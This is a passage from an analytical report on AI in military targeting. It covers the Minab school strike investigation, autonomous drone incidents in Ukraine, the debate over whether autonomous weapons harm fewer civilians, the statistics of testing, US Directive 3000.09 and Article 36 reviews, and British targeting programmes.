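Just Security argues that failing to verify the building breached the duty to take precautions, regardless of what anyone believed about it. But a war crime generally requires intent and knowledge, and a mistake based on an old database entry would fall well short of that. The analysis suggests that dereliction of duty, an offence under US military law, is a more realistic charge because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school.

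Bo is less forgiving, arguing that the failure to check was so obvious, and its result so foreseeable, that it is hard to deny that the targeting staff at least consciously accepted the risk. This is a strong claim to make before anyone has published what the staff saw. An officer who ignored a warning about the school would be far more culpable than one who received a file from another agency that contained no such warning.

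The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. This standard is lower than the one for a criminal conviction. News reports differ about which crime. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story in Gulf News, quotes a UN statement about launching indiscriminate attacks, while EconoTimes quotes a finding about directing an attack at a civilian object. The White House rejected the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission had written to Washington three times without a reply.

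### The unpublished review

The Pentagon's findings could resolve much of this. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported that by mid-March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation. A general from outside Central Command led an independent review. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since.

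Officials have given different reasons for the delay. In May, Admiral Cooper said the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that more than two dozen senators asked in July for an unclassified version of the findings, and that the Pentagon answered that the work was continuing. A few weeks earlier, President Trump had said, "I don't think it was us." Another official told CNN that investigators needed to look further into failures that went back years, according to a report carried by KEYT, a Californian television station.

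In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also covered the plan. On 23 October, the report was still unpublished and had no release date.

A short summary would not settle the main dispute. To measure Maven's influence, investigators would have to publish the building's full database history, including every review and the 2019 note, along with the list officers had before they used Maven and the list Maven recommended. If the school was on the earlier list for the first day, the software passed on an old error, but if Maven moved it up from a low priority or selected it from thousands of dormant entries, the software had a larger part in the deaths.

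### Ten drones near Bakhmut

During a 2024 test in Ukraine, a swarm of ten autonomous drones flew into a field near Bakhmut, selected their own targets, and killed at least two soldiers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that this was probably the first time autonomous drones had killed people. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said of the selected area.

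The test shows that a small manufacturer could build a weapon that attacked people without human approval of each target. This account contains no evidence of a failure, since the dead were combatants and nothing points to misidentification, old data or a bad estimate of civilian harm. But one test with two known deaths is too little to establish an error rate or show that the weapon is reliable, and a drone maker has a commercial reason to describe the test as a success.

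The location near Bakhmut also lowered the risk of hitting civilians, because nearly everyone in a front-line field is likely to be a soldier. Kokhanovskyy's description, taken literally, suggests that civilians' protection came mainly from the choice of area. A drone that attacks everyone in its area would also attack soldiers who are trying to surrender, whom the law protects.

Other Ukrainian developers are less confident, including Matviyuk, who told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Missing a target is a different error from choosing the wrong one, so his remark does not show that the Bakhmut drones endangered civilians.

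Video from all ten drones, with the software's detections and confidence scores, would show what each one selected and what it hit. It might show whether the software had selected the two soldiers or a vehicle they happened to be standing near. Surveillance of the field before launch would show how the drones' users knew no civilians were there.

### The drone at the petrol station

A Russian drone killed three sheltering civilians in Zaporizhzhia after failing to clear a building on its way to its target, the propane tanks at a petrol station. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that forensic analysis found no link to a human operator during the flight and that the drone steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

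The lack of a link to an operator is good evidence that nobody was flying the drone when it crashed, but it does not by itself prove that the drone chose its own target. A cruise missile can also fly without an operator to coordinates that a person has entered. If the Russian team entered the location of particular tanks and used AI only for steering, a person had chosen the target, and the drone would be semi-autonomous under US policy. If the team told it to search for anything that looked like a propane tank, it was an autonomous weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators selected a category of target, which favours the second reading. Examining the mission file and the software would establish which reading is correct.

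The known facts suggest that the drone's navigation failed. It hit or clipped something on its way, and it may have identified the tanks correctly. Distribution shift could have contributed if the vision system misjudged an unfamiliar building, but wind, damage or a weak motor could also have caused the collision. No report so far suggests that an outdated database or a language model's false statement caused the deaths.

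People also made decisions before launch that put civilians at risk. A petrol station is a lawful target only if it contributes to military action, and exploding propane could kill people nearby even if the drone flew perfectly. We don't know whether the operators estimated that harm. Once the drone was in the air, nobody could watch its camera, notice the people sheltering and turn it away. An operator with a live picture might have done so, but piloted drones also crash into buildings, and an operator whose radio link was jammed could not have turned the drone away either.

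Investigators would learn most from the drone's memory, if it survived the explosion. The last images, the objects the software detected and the steering commands would show whether the software missed the building or detected it but the drone could not climb in time. Investigators would also need to check the radio equipment. If the drone was built without a receiver, its operators launched it knowing they could not recall it. If jamming cut the link in flight, investigators would need to find out what the drone was programmed to do next.

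## Could autonomous weapons harm fewer civilians than soldiers do?

People prepared and approved the strike on the school in Minab, and armed forces were killing civilians by mistake long before they had AI. Supporters of autonomous weapons therefore want to compare machines with real soldiers, who get tired, frightened and angry. If machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers, insisting on human control could lead to more civilian deaths.

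### Arkin's argument

Ronald Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, gives several reasons why robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. One is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who waits to see whether an approaching car will stop risks being killed by a bomb, while a robot can wait because the army would lose only a machine.

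Robots also feel no fear or anger. Arkin lists several causes of war crimes, including heavy losses that make troops want revenge, unclear orders, and pressure from above for a high body count. A robot would not want revenge, but it would not stop a commander from seeking a high body count.

Under stress, people tend to fit new information to what they already believe, which Arkin calls "scenario fulfillment". His example is the USS Vincennes's attack on the Iranian airliner. He also expects robots to have better sensors, such as radar that works through walls, and to combine information from many sources faster than a person could. A robot working alongside soldiers might also deter them from committing crimes by recording what they do.

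Arkin thinks robots could outperform soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, but "not soon and not easily", and his prototype had run only in simulation. He also supported a UN expert's 2013 call for a moratorium, to last until the technology met international standards.

Several of these advantages do not require full autonomy. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone is not in danger either, so can also wait before firing, and human operators can use better sensors too. Only an autonomous weapon can attack without a communications link or faster than a person can decide.

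### Precision, jamming and speed

The American law professors Anderson and Waxman argue in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* that automation might reduce misidentification, or let forces predict civilian harm better or use smaller explosive charges. A ban, they argue, would give up these possible gains before anyone knew how large they were. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, they concede that nobody can say how much harm automation would prevent, but write that it would be "morally wrong not to seek such gains".

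They do not expect early autonomous weapons to weigh lives against military advantage. A responsible state could program a weapon to hold fire whenever it detected a person within a set distance of the target.

Anderson and Waxman also point out that an unlawful autonomous weapon is easier to build than a lawful one. A state that ignores harm to civilians can skip the hardest engineering, and its opponents may then need autonomous defences to keep up.

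An enemy can jam or hack the link between an operator and a weapon, and one remedy is a weapon that needs no link. Jamming has already pushed drone makers in Ukraine in this direction. But instead of choosing its own target, a weapon that loses its link could return, hold fire, or continue towards a target that a person had already picked. These options may let the enemy escape, so jamming is a good military reason for autonomy, but it is not evidence that autonomy protects civilians.

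In the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions, and decide when and where to use them. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to train and certify the staff who plan such missions, set out what commanders must do before launch, restrict targets and situations, and investigate unintended attacks. A database of mishaps, like the one for aviation safety, could spread the lessons. These are sensible safeguards, but Deveraux's idea of control is so broad that it would also cover landmines, which people design and place without controlling who steps on them.

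Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, says there is "no moral high ground in using inferior technology" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Anduril CEO Palmer Luckey*). His best example, reported in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anduril founder Palmer Lucky*, is a landmine that cannot tell a school bus full of children from Russian armour. A mine that could tell them apart would clearly be better, but a landmine is a very crude weapon, and improving on it does not show that autonomous weapons would harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. Luckey also has a stake in the answer, because he makes weapons and is one of the leaders of Project Meridian, a Pentagon initiative on future autonomous weapons (Gault, 2026, *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*).

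Armed forces may adopt autonomous weapons whether or not the humanitarian argument for them is right. Heller (2023) expects the weapons to become ubiquitous because of their military advantages.

### The human record

In October 2015, a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 staff and patients. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, including seven children in his family. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) reports that the military had interpreted ordinary actions, such as "gingerly loading" a package into a car, as signs of an Islamic State plot.

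Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan, according to CNA (2018), a US research organisation. In one case in 2011, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week saw girls on a nearby ridge cutting grass for their animals. The soldiers mistook a sickle for a weapon, and took the girls for men because they were carrying the grass in their headscarves instead of wearing them. The resulting attack killed one girl and wounded four.

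For Iraq and Syria, by contrast, Hathaway and Khan report that misidentification played a part in only 4% of the cases that the US military accepted as credible. At the sites that New York Times reporters visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Failure to detect civilians contributed to 37% of the credible cases at those sites and nearly three-quarters of the casualties. Human error rates therefore depend on the war and on who investigates.

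This record supports Arkin's low opinion of human judgement under pressure, but it also weakens his argument about self-protection. The drone crew in Kabul faced no danger from the car and still misread what they saw. In Afghanistan, drones caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft, according to a study cited by CNA, even though the drones had excellent cameras and their crews were safe. CNA blames a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing, and says that faith in the technology had led forces to adopt inadequate procedures. The result applies to one period of one war, but it suggests that a weapon should not be judged by its sensors alone.

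Soldiers can also improve. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan planned operations more carefully and studied normal civilian activity in an area before acting. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. An autonomous weapon should therefore have to outperform well-prepared soldiers, not just the ones who made the worst mistakes.

Not everyone who has seen such mistakes favours machines. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his Ranger platoon's 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 to argue for human judgement.

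### What a fair comparison needs

Machines can look safer than soldiers simply because they are used on easier missions. In this invented example, machines are twice as likely as soldiers to attack civilians by mistake, both at sea and in towns.

| Setting | Mistaken attacks by soldiers | Mistaken attacks by machines |
|---|---|---|
| At sea | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 9 of 900 (1%) |
| In towns | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
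| Total | 81 of 1,000 (8.1%) | 29 of 1,000 (2.9%) |

Autonomous weapons have a much lower overall error rate than soldiers because 90% of the weapons' attacks are at sea. Researchers therefore have to compare the two on the same kinds of mission, in similar weather and with similar numbers of civilians nearby.

A fair comparison also requires giving soldiers and robots the same information. If a robot has a thermal camera and a soldier has only binoculars, the robot's success may be due to the camera. The most useful test would compare soldiers using their current equipment, soldiers using the robot's sensors and software, and the robot by itself. If soldiers with the robot's sensors and software harmed as few civilians as the robot did, armies could protect civilians equally well without giving up human approval of attacks.

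Researchers would have to count missed targets too, since a weapon that never fires kills no civilians. Arkin's own standard is that a robot must obey the law better than soldiers do without being worse at the mission. Investigators should also visit the sites of both human and machine attacks, or whichever kind has poorer records will seem to have killed fewer people.

If autonomous weapons harmed fewer civilians than soldiers do, critics could face a legal argument for using them. Attackers must take feasible precautions when choosing weapons, and CNA suggests that this might oblige a state to use autonomous weapons where they put civilians at lower risk. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* argues that international discussions about the dangers of these weapons address only half of the responsibility to protect civilians.

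### Fewer errors per strike, more deaths

Even a fair comparison of error rates leaves out how often each side attacks. The number of mistaken attacks is

number of attacks × share that hit civilians by mistake.

Suppose soldiers wrongly attack civilians in 10% of their attacks and machines in 4%.

| Attacker | Attacks | Error rate | Mistaken attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 100 | 10% | 10 |
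| Machines | 100 | 4% | 4 |
| Machines | 250 | 4% | 10 |
| Machines | 400 | 4% | 16 |

If each mistaken attack kills the same number of civilians, the machines kill fewer civilians only if they make fewer than 2.5 times as many attacks as the soldiers would have. At 400 attacks, they kill more civilians than the soldiers would have, even though each attack is less than half as likely to be a mistake.

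The error rate may also rise with the number of attacks. Commanders usually have good evidence for only some of their targets, and a force with weapons to spare may attack doubtful ones too. Israeli officers said they did this when they lowered Lavender's threshold. If 4% of the first 100 attacks and 8% of the next 300 were mistaken, there would be 28 mistaken attacks in total.

Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Gault that with AI "targets are created at higher speed and higher frequency", and that forces then attack them more quickly. He was speaking mainly about systems that recommend targets, but cheap autonomous drones could also speed up attacks, because each attack would no longer need a pilot.

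More attacks do not always mean more deaths, because some may replace worse ones. Suppose the 400 machine attacks replaced the soldiers' 100 attacks and also 50 artillery barrages, 12 of which would have hit civilians. There would then be 16 mistakes instead of 22. Attacks might also shorten a war or stop an enemy from shelling a town. To judge the total effect, researchers have to estimate which attacks would have happened without the machines, and that is much harder than counting errors.

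### From ship defence to attacks in towns

Autonomous weapons are least controversial when they defend ships against missiles. A missile that skims the sea stays below the horizon until it is close. If it appears 20 kilometres away and flies at 700 metres a second, the crew has less than 29 seconds to detect it, identify it and shoot it down. Several missiles may arrive together. Systems such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun can therefore fire automatically, and Deveraux writes that this kind of protection is generally accepted as necessary.

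The target is also unusually easy to recognise, because few civilian objects fly low and very fast towards a warship. Robert Sparrow's essay *Robots and Respect* distinguishes automatic systems like Phalanx from more complex weapons that, even when working perfectly, leave some uncertainty about what they will attack and why.

Fatal errors happen even in air defence, a much simpler setting than a town. In one of the Patriot accidents in Iraq in 2003, the system classified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. CNA reports that the operator switched the launchers to their firing mode without examining the track, and the system fired a few seconds later, killing the pilot.

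In a town, civilians and fighters may look alike, and even someone who knows the area can find a person's behaviour ambiguous. Speed is also a weaker argument for autonomous weapons there when the target is a building. Anderson and Waxman accept that a weapon could be lawful where there are few civilians but unlawful in urban fighting.

CNA recommends introducing autonomy in easier settings and learning from experience before moving to harder ones. This is more prudent than starting in a city, but even a thousand successful interceptions at sea would provide almost no evidence about whether a weapon can recognise a farmer carrying a spade as a civilian.

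### Human dignity

Many critics would object to a drone choosing whom to kill even if it identified enemy fighters correctly every time, because a machine cannot understand what it means to end a life, and no person would have decided that this particular individual should die. Camosy (2026) writes in *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* that leaving lives at the mercy of robots violates the principles of our civilisation. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) fears that military AI will dehumanise civilians by reducing them to data points. The ICRC blog's proposed ban on weapons that target people would follow from this objection, which does not apply to a gun that shoots down missiles.

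Anderson and Waxman reply that it matters morally whether a weapon reliably behaves as it should, not whether a human or a machine makes the decision. Artillery crews already kill people they have never seen or thought about individually. A civilian who would survive a machine's attack but die in a soldier's has a strong reason to prefer the machine.

They add that people will come to trust machines with lives as driverless cars and surgical robots prove safer than humans. That comparison is weaker, because a weapon, unlike a car, is meant to kill enemy soldiers.

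The disagreement is hardest to resolve if autonomous weapons do save lives. If they would kill 50 civilians in a war where soldiers would kill 100, supporters of an absolute ban would be accepting 50 more deaths to avoid a particular way of killing. They could avoid this conclusion by showing that soldiers with the same sensors would kill about as few civilians. Otherwise, they have to defend the ban despite the additional deaths.

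### Easier wars and faster escalation

A government that can fight without risking its own soldiers may go to war more readily. Accurate weapons could make this more likely by making war seem less harmful to civilians. If autonomous weapons reduced civilian deaths per war by 30% but made wars 50% more common, total civilian deaths would rise by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05).

Anderson and Waxman answer that withholding safer weapons to discourage leaders from fighting would hold soldiers and civilians hostage. The objection that safer weapons make leaders more willing to fight would also apply to body armour, high-altitude bombing and remotely piloted drones. Easier intervention may also be good if it stops a massacre. Politics and diplomacy affect the number of wars far more than any one weapon does.

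This is a strong argument against deliberately keeping war dangerous, but it does not show that the effect on the number of wars is small, and it does not address accidental escalation. If two navies' autonomous boats meet and one misclassifies a turn as an attack, they could exchange fire before either government knows. Anderson and Waxman themselves list unpredicted interactions between such systems as a danger. Governments could reduce the risk by letting the boats fire only at incoming weapons, though a boat might still misidentify a harmless drone as one.

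### The same mistake in every machine

Autonomous weapons with a very low average error rate could still cause a disaster if they all made the same mistake at once. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have a 1% chance of wrongly attacking a civilian on a given day, and their mistakes are independent. They will make about ten wrongful attacks a day. Now suppose 1,000 identical drones work perfectly except in a kind of haze that occurs one day in a hundred, when each one wrongly attacks a civilian. The daily average is still ten, but all 1,000 mistakes happen on the same day, perhaps before anyone can intervene.

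Human errors can spread, as software flaws can, since a false intelligence report can mislead every unit that receives it. Once engineers find a software flaw, they can fix the whole fleet with one update. Commanders could also send out a few drones first, or use different software in different units so that one flaw would not affect them all. But commanders can stop drones already in the air only if the drones can receive an order, and a weapon built to work without a communications link may not be able to.

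## Can such weapons be tested well enough before use?

If a flaw would make a whole fleet of drones attack civilians in haze, engineers should find it before the fleet is deployed. States check new weapons mainly by having lawyers examine whether the law permits them and testers measure how they behave. With an autonomous weapon, the lawyers need the testers' results, because the weapon's legality may depend on how often it picks the wrong target.

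### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state that has joined the treaty to determine whether the use of a new weapon "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. This duty, known as a weapons review, applies whether a state develops the weapon or buys it. Lawyers in the defence ministry or the armed forces usually lead the review, with advice from engineers and doctors, and no international body checks their conclusions.

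Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, as treaties ban poison gas and blinding lasers. They also ask whether it would cause soldiers needless suffering, and whether forces can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. The last question is easy to answer for a rifle, since a soldier will decide whom to shoot. For an autonomous weapon, reviewers need to know how often the software would choose the wrong target in the places where the army plans to use it, which they can't learn from the manufacturer's sales material.

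Article 36 sets no test method or pass mark, and it does not require states to publish anything. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but only a small minority are known to have a standing review procedure, and results rarely become public. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of the conditions in which a weapon fails would help an enemy. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether a review was rigorous or a formality.

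The United States never ratified the protocol, but Pentagon rules require legal reviews of new weapons anyway.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands

As a second check on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get input from an operator.

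Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. At the second stage, the officials verify, among other things, that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, lawyers have completed their review, and engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

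The directive does not specify how much confidence is enough. It requires one official to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so figures may exist in other documents. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A single number for all weapons would make little sense, because a ship's missile defences and a drone over a city pose very different dangers. But without published numbers, nobody outside the Pentagon can judge whether a particular approval was cautious.

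Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at objects such as missiles
- supervised weapons that protect drones and uncrewed vessels in the same way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The directive does not apply to mines, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing and a legal review.

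Most of these exemptions cover uses that put few civilians at risk. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is easier to apply too broadly. According to Just Security, some weapons that can act fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because it is policy to use them that way. Commanders need specific approval to use them fully autonomously, but no technical limit in the weapon enforces this rule.

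Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite clarified the process without adding major new limits, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the risks. The public also has little evidence of how the process works in practice. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was staying quiet about its senior reviews nine months after the rewrite took effect.

### The overdue revision

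The update that President Trump ordered in June was due on 3 September 2026, but no new version seems to have become public by early December.

Sources disagree about whether the directive's requirement for appropriate human judgement still applies. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a January Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" it. That is probably too strong, since the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described the directive as US policy in March, and Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, treats the requirement as in force in the summer. Liang reads the memo more narrowly, as a sign that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints.

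In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to adopt only AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the revised directive applied that definition, a weapon could not qualify just by doing well in the conditions its designers planned for. The memorandum also calls for standard test methods by early October and an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

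### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose that each time a weapon meets a civilian vehicle, it attacks by mistake with probability p. If the encounters are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can't observe p directly, but they can rule out values that would make a clean run very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains, the 95% upper bound, satisfies

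(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 encounters without a mistake, the true error rate could still be 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean encounters, and every mistake along the way adds to the total.

| Mistakes during the trials | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
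| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. Where military vehicles are rare, a detector may have to wrongly flag no more than about one civilian vehicle in 5,000 for nearly all its alarms to be right. Showing that would take 15,000 encounters with civilian vehicles without a single false alarm. Trials against tanks would not count, because they measure how many targets the weapon fails to detect.

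A weapon also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the rate allowed, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a mistake. For a 90% chance, the true rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000.

Manufacturers will be tempted to repeat a failed test until the weapon passes. A weapon with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 encounters has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Testers have to count the failed attempts too, unless the engineers can show that they found and removed the cause.

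The trials must also be independent. Ten passes over the same parked lorry are closer to one trial than to ten. If a test includes 3,000 encounters but only 30 vehicles, the upper bound may be nearer 1 in 10 than 1 in 1,000.

Engineers can reduce the number of trials by testing safeguards separately. Suppose a camera and a heat sensor each miss 1 civilian in 100, and the weapon holds fire if either one detects somebody. About 300 trials per sensor without a miss would support each figure. If the sensors fail independently, together they miss only 1 civilian in 10,000. Showing that by testing the whole weapon would take 30,000 trials without a miss. Separate testing can replace those trials only if the failures are independent, and they are not if, for example, heavy rain blinds both sensors at once.

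### Trials that resemble the battlefield

This arithmetic holds only if the trials are a fair sample of the encounters the weapon will have in war. Suppose a weapon completes 3,000 clean trials on clear days, and the army then sends it somewhere that is dusty one day in five. If it wrongly attacks 10% of the civilian vehicles it meets in dust, its overall error rate is about 2%, twenty times the 0.1% limit that the test seemed to establish.

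Testers could include dust, but they would also need to include snow, smoke, darkness, forests and towns. Four kinds of weather, five kinds of terrain, and day or night make 40 combinations. If testers spread 3,000 trials evenly, each combination gets 75, which is enough to rule out only error rates above about 4% for that combination. These combinations also vary only how things look, not the share of vehicles that are military or who drives a particular kind of truck.

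Testers cannot draw a random sample of conditions from a war that has not started. The enemy will choose some of those conditions, perhaps after studying captured weapons. Testers can play the enemy and try decoys or camouflage, as the directive's requirement for adaptive adversaries implies, but they can only try tricks they think of.

Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical. A million runs without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in a million, but only in the simulator. The simulator will not include families sheltering from the sun beneath parked military lorries if its designers never imagined them. Engineers learn more from a simulated failure than from a simulated success, because they can recreate the failure on a test range and see whether it happens there too.

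Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly reply that no army tests a soldier's judgement in 3,000 life-and-death encounters, or tests artillery in a representative sample of battlefield conditions before issuing it. But a shell follows the same physics on the range and at the front, so range tests predict its accuracy in battle well, while tests of an image recogniser often do not. Soldiers also do not all share the same hidden flaw, as copies of the same software can.

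CSIS argues that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from weapons it already uses in Ukraine. It proposes experimenting with autonomy now in US exercises, and studying after each mission how the system behaved and where it failed. This would provide many more trials than a formal test programme, but without real civilians or a real enemy. The results would therefore be most useful for weapons whose performance depends little on either, such as defences against missiles at sea.

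### A weapon that changes after approval

Retraining replaces part of a weapon that officials have already approved. The directive encourages this by requiring tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the software with new data, which is useful when an enemy changes camouflage every month. But retraining can make a recogniser worse at something it used to do well, as happened to one detector in the European tests on military footage.

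If a weapon received new software every week, and each version had to be shown from scratch to have an error rate below 1 in 1,000, testers would need 156,000 error-free trials a year. The directive requires less. A modified weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, putting it outside the scope of that approval. After smaller changes, testers check that critical safety features have not degraded. The directive sets no threshold for when a series of small changes becomes substantial, and after 52 weekly updates the software may have little in common with the approved version.

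Testers can avoid starting again after each update by running the old and new versions on the same recordings. If the two versions give different results for 200 of 100,000 vehicles, people can examine those 200 to see whether the update helped. The comparison cannot show how the new version handles scenes that nobody has recorded. It is also less useful if developers train on the recordings, so some should stay hidden from them.

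A weapon that kept learning during a mission would be even harder to test, because it could change between the last test and the attack. Armies can avoid this by locking the software before launch and saving the new data for the next version, which can be tested before use.

### Software that may not count as a weapon

A program that ranks targets for people to approve might fall outside both checks. Article 36 covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Lawyers can reasonably argue that targeting software is a means or method, but a state could classify it as an office tool for intelligence staff. The US directive excludes systems that "are not weapon systems", although such a program can influence many more attacks than any single drone.

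CSIS wants the directive to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands the weapons. That would extend the directive to fully automated kill chains, but not to systems such as Lavender and Maven, where a person gave the approval.

Decision-support systems therefore need a different kind of test, in which reviewers use the program to work through realistic cases at wartime speed. Testers would have to repeat it if commanders cut the time for each review from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, even if the software stayed the same.

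### Operating limits, incidents and logs

*The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro, 2026) proposes overseeing a weapon throughout its life and building constraints into its design. An approval could apply only to the software version, kinds of target, terrain and weather that testers had covered. This would make the test statistics more meaningful, because 3,000 trials can represent desert roads in daylight far better than they can represent war in general. Designers could also program the weapon not to attack outside a boundary on the map.

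After a weapon is approved, incidents show whether the tests were right. According to Liang, a bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Even a few reports can give good reason to doubt the tests. If a weapon's true rate of mistaken attacks were 1 in 1,000, the chance of two or more mistakes in its first 200 attacks would be less than 2%. A commander who received two reports of mistakes that early would have good reason to ground the weapon.

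The opposite inference, that a weapon is accurate because no mistakes have been reported, is riskier. Two hundred attacks without a reported mistake may only mean that nobody looked for bodies. In February 2024 the United States carried out a series of strikes with help from Project Maven. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* recounts how an investigation by Airwars and the Independent newspaper later revealed that the United States had acknowledged killing a civilian in the strikes.

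The Senate bill would also require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic. To reconstruct an attack, investigators need the software version, the sensor images, the confidence scores, the limits the commander set and any orders that reached the weapon. A one-way drone destroys its own memory when it hits something, so it would have to transmit these records during the flight or carry a recorder that survives the explosion. If the enemy jams the drone's radio, only the recorder would work, and it might add noticeably to the price of a cheap drone.

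None of these measures works well if the people who want the weapon also judge the test results. Independent testers would choose the trials, keep some recordings hidden and count every failed attempt.

### Cuts to the people who check

In the United States, this testing is largely the responsibility of the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the officials who buy them. In a May 2025 memo, defense secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous size. In its 2027 budget request, the Pentagon then proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. It also requested roughly $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had begun in late 2025 with $225 million, according to CSIS.

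Software can automate some testing, and a smaller office may work faster, but the number of systems to test is about to rise steeply. The Senate committee's bill would add to the office's work by making it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons function as intended against enemies who adapt. The U.S. House of Representatives' later *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, lists provisions on deputy directors for the office, a repository for test and evaluation, and regional test hubs.

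Cuts to civilian-harm staff left Central Command with one specialist instead of ten. These specialists help establish whom a strike killed, and without them engineers may never learn that a weapon that did well in tests is making mistakes in use.

### Britain's targeting programmes

Britain is expanding AI-assisted targeting quickly. Its 2025 defence review promised £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect weapons systems, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*. The army's part of this web is Asgard, which uses AI to link sensors with artillery, tanks and other weapons so commanders can strike faster. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* reports that the stated aim is an army "ten times more lethal" than before.

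In January 2026 the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that will develop Asgard's software over four years. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* describes their products as autonomous targeting systems, while the ministry calls them "decision-supporting capabilities". The difference could matter for the review, because it is easier to treat software as not being a weapon if it only supports decisions.

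The ministry says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon, and that weapons using AI must have "context-appropriate human involvement". Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, calls this wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The phrase could describe a careful examination of each target or a brief glance at a list. A tester would need to know how long the person has to decide, what evidence they see, and how many errors they must catch.

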